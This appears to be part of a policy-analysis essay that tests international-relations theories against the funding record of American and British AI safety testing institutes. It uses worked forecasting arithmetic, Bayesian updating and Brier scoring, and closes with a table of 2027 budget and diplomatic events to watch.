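| Keohane's account of institutions | The US stays in the Network because leaving gains it little | Right so far |
| Basic burden-sharing | The US holds back as Britain pays more | Right about appropriations, wrong about the request |
| Joint products | The US pays for its own security and industry but may share less | Closest to the record |

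This comparison unfairly favors the joint-product model, because that model could have explained almost any budget as the price of private benefits to the United States. It would not have predicted $10 million or $28 million. The restored access is also hard to explain with the coercive version. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, attributes the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister. Britain may have offered something privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

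A much simpler rule predicted funding better. Assuming that CAISI would get the same amount as the year before would have given the exact figure for fiscal 2025 and 2026. Any theory used to forecast budgets should have to be more accurate than that rule.

### Turning a yearly risk into a forecast

If a state has a 5 per cent chance of leaving an institution each year, it has a 77 per cent chance of staying for five years (0.95^5). The chance that all ten members of a network stay that long is 8 per cent. These figures assume that the risk is the same every year and that one exit doesn't affect another.

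The Network's own record is too short to show whether 5 per cent is right. Ten members launched it in November 2024, and UK AISI still named the same ten on 23 July 2026. There has been no public sign of an exit since. By late November 2026, the Network therefore seemed to have gone 20 member-years (ten members for two years each) without an exit.

A run of 20 safe member-years is possible even if the risk is fairly high. If the yearly risk is *p*, the probability of such a run is (1 − *p*)^20. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, because a higher risk would produce such a run less than one time in 20. Counting only the 20 months to the July list gives 16.7 member-years and a bound of 16 per cent.

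The record so far can't rule out an annual risk of 14 per cent, which would give a member only a 47 per cent chance of staying five years. The bound would be higher if members tended to leave together. If all ten members of the Network always made the same choice, there would be only two independent years of evidence, and the bound would be 78 per cent.

A best guess, unlike the upper bound, depends on the exit rate a forecaster starts with. A forecaster who starts with 5 per cent a year can treat that as one imaginary exit in 20 member-years. Adding the Network's 20 real member-years gives one exit in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, which means a member has an 88 per cent chance of staying five years. Starting from the rate for treaty organisations, about one exit a year per 1,100 memberships, would raise that chance to over 99 per cent. The estimate still depends more on the starting rate than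 on the Network's record so far.

A government can also stay a member while cutting its funding. Suppose that each year a government has a 5 per cent chance of leaving and, if it stays, a 10 per cent chance of making a deep cut to its institute. The chance that it avoids both for five years is (0.95 × 0.90)^5, or 46 per cent. Forecasts should therefore name a sum, a date and a source, such as "Congress will appropriate less than $8 million for CAISI in fiscal 2028".

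### Updating and scoring it

A new sign should change a forecast only to the extent that it is more likely before one outcome than the other. Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 gave that cut to below $8 million a 15 per cent chance, or odds of 0.18 (0.15 / 0.85), and the White House then removed CAISI's director. If the forecaster thinks a dismissal is twice as likely when a deep cut is coming as when one isn't, the odds double to 0.35 and the chance rises to 26 per cent.

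The next two signs are the Commerce Department deleting its web page on testing agreements and the administration stopping CAISI from publishing. Doubling the odds of a cut for each would raise its chance to 59 per cent. But these signs are harder to use because all three may reflect a single decision to bring the centre under closer political control. In that case, the second and third add little, and the forecast should stay near 26 per cent.

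The request for $28 million, however, is evidence against a deep cut. If such a request is six times as likely when no deep cut is coming, the chance of a deep cut falls from 26 to about 6 per cent. These multipliers are invented, and two careful people might choose quite different ones, but writing them down shows where they disagree.

Signs that don't commit anyone to action should get multipliers close to 1. In November 2026 members of both parties in the House launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already had more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. Its members might later help CAISI, but joining did not commit them to vote for more money.

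The Brier score measures how good a forecast was, and lower scores are better. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Forecast chance of a cut | Score if there is no cut | Score if there is a cut |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 26% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 59% | 0.35 | 0.17 |

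One result isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster is skilled or lucky. A forecaster needs dozens of questions, covering several countries and kinds of support, and should compare their average score with the score from always predicting no change. The questions also have to be written down before the results are known, or the forecaster may be tempted to count the renaming of an institution as a withdrawal of support.

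### What to watch in 2027

Congress may not settle CAISI's fiscal 2027 budget until spring. The House had passed three of the 12 regular spending bills by 30 November 2026 and the Senate none, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office has sent Congress the exceptions it wants in a stopgap law lasting until 31 March. The exceptions Akin describes include NASA's Moon programme, missile defence and submarines, but not CAISI, though Akin doesn't claim to list them all.

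A long delay would make even a full increase hard to spend within the fiscal year. At a yearly rate of $11 million, CAISI would have spent $5.5 million by the end of March. If it then received the full $28 million, it would have $22.5 million for the remaining six months, a rate of $45 million a year. It might carry some of that over, since the account that funds NIST's laboratories carried $81 million from fiscal 2025 into fiscal 2026. The increase might then not affect staff numbers until 2028.

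Congress could also extend the stopgap for the whole year. Funding increases would then need specific exceptions to take effect, according to Mondaq. For example, if there is a 70 per cent chance that Congress passes a regular spending bill, and a 60 per cent chance that such a bill would raise CAISI's funding, the chance of an increase is 42 per cent, leaving aside the small chance of an exception.

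A stopgap funding bill or a government shutdown would be weak evidence about support for AI testing. The dispute in early December was largely about money for the war with Iran, so if staff were sent home because of it, that would not mean support for testing had fallen.

| When | Event | Result that would support a theory | Result that would count against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Regular appropriation for CAISI | An increase justified by American security or industry supports the joint-product model | An increase after Britain's own increase counts against basic burden-sharing |
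| From 1 February, though presidents often miss the date | Budget request for fiscal 2028 | A request near $100m supports Krasner's idea that crises change policy | A return to about $10m counts against it |
| Any large American model release | AISI's access before release | Washington demanding money or work in return supports coercive hegemony | Prompt access without conditions counts against it |
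| During 2027 | The UK's G20 presidency | Several states pledging money on condition that others do supports the k-group idea | A funded scheme without the US counts against the need for a hegemon |
| During 2027 | Britain's Spending Review | A cut to AISI after American spending grows supports basic burden-sharing | Steady British funding in that case counts against it |
| During 2027 | UN Global Dialogue in New York | Broad statements with no money support the prediction that states underpay | New long-term funding for the UN's AI panel counts against it |
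| By the end of 2027 | The Network's next joint test | A new test led by any members supports Keohane | A second full year without one counts against him |

The fiscal 2028 budget request will be the first that the administration has completed since the attack on Hugging Face, so it will be a better test of whether the crisis changed American policy than the earlier $28 million request.

The G20 may be the hardest test of cooperation because the United States and China are both members. According to LBC, Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, and AI will be the main focus of its G20 presidency. President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in November that states could take different approaches to overseeing models (Libnanews, 2026). Agreement on common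 standards would be progress on coordination, but only a budget line would show that G20 members will pay for testing.

An unscheduled event could matter more than any of these. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If another serious incident occurs in 2027, forecasters should compare budgets and staff numbers from before it with those 12 and 24 months later. An increase at 12 months that has disappeared by 24 would suggest that alarm can raise funding only temporarily.
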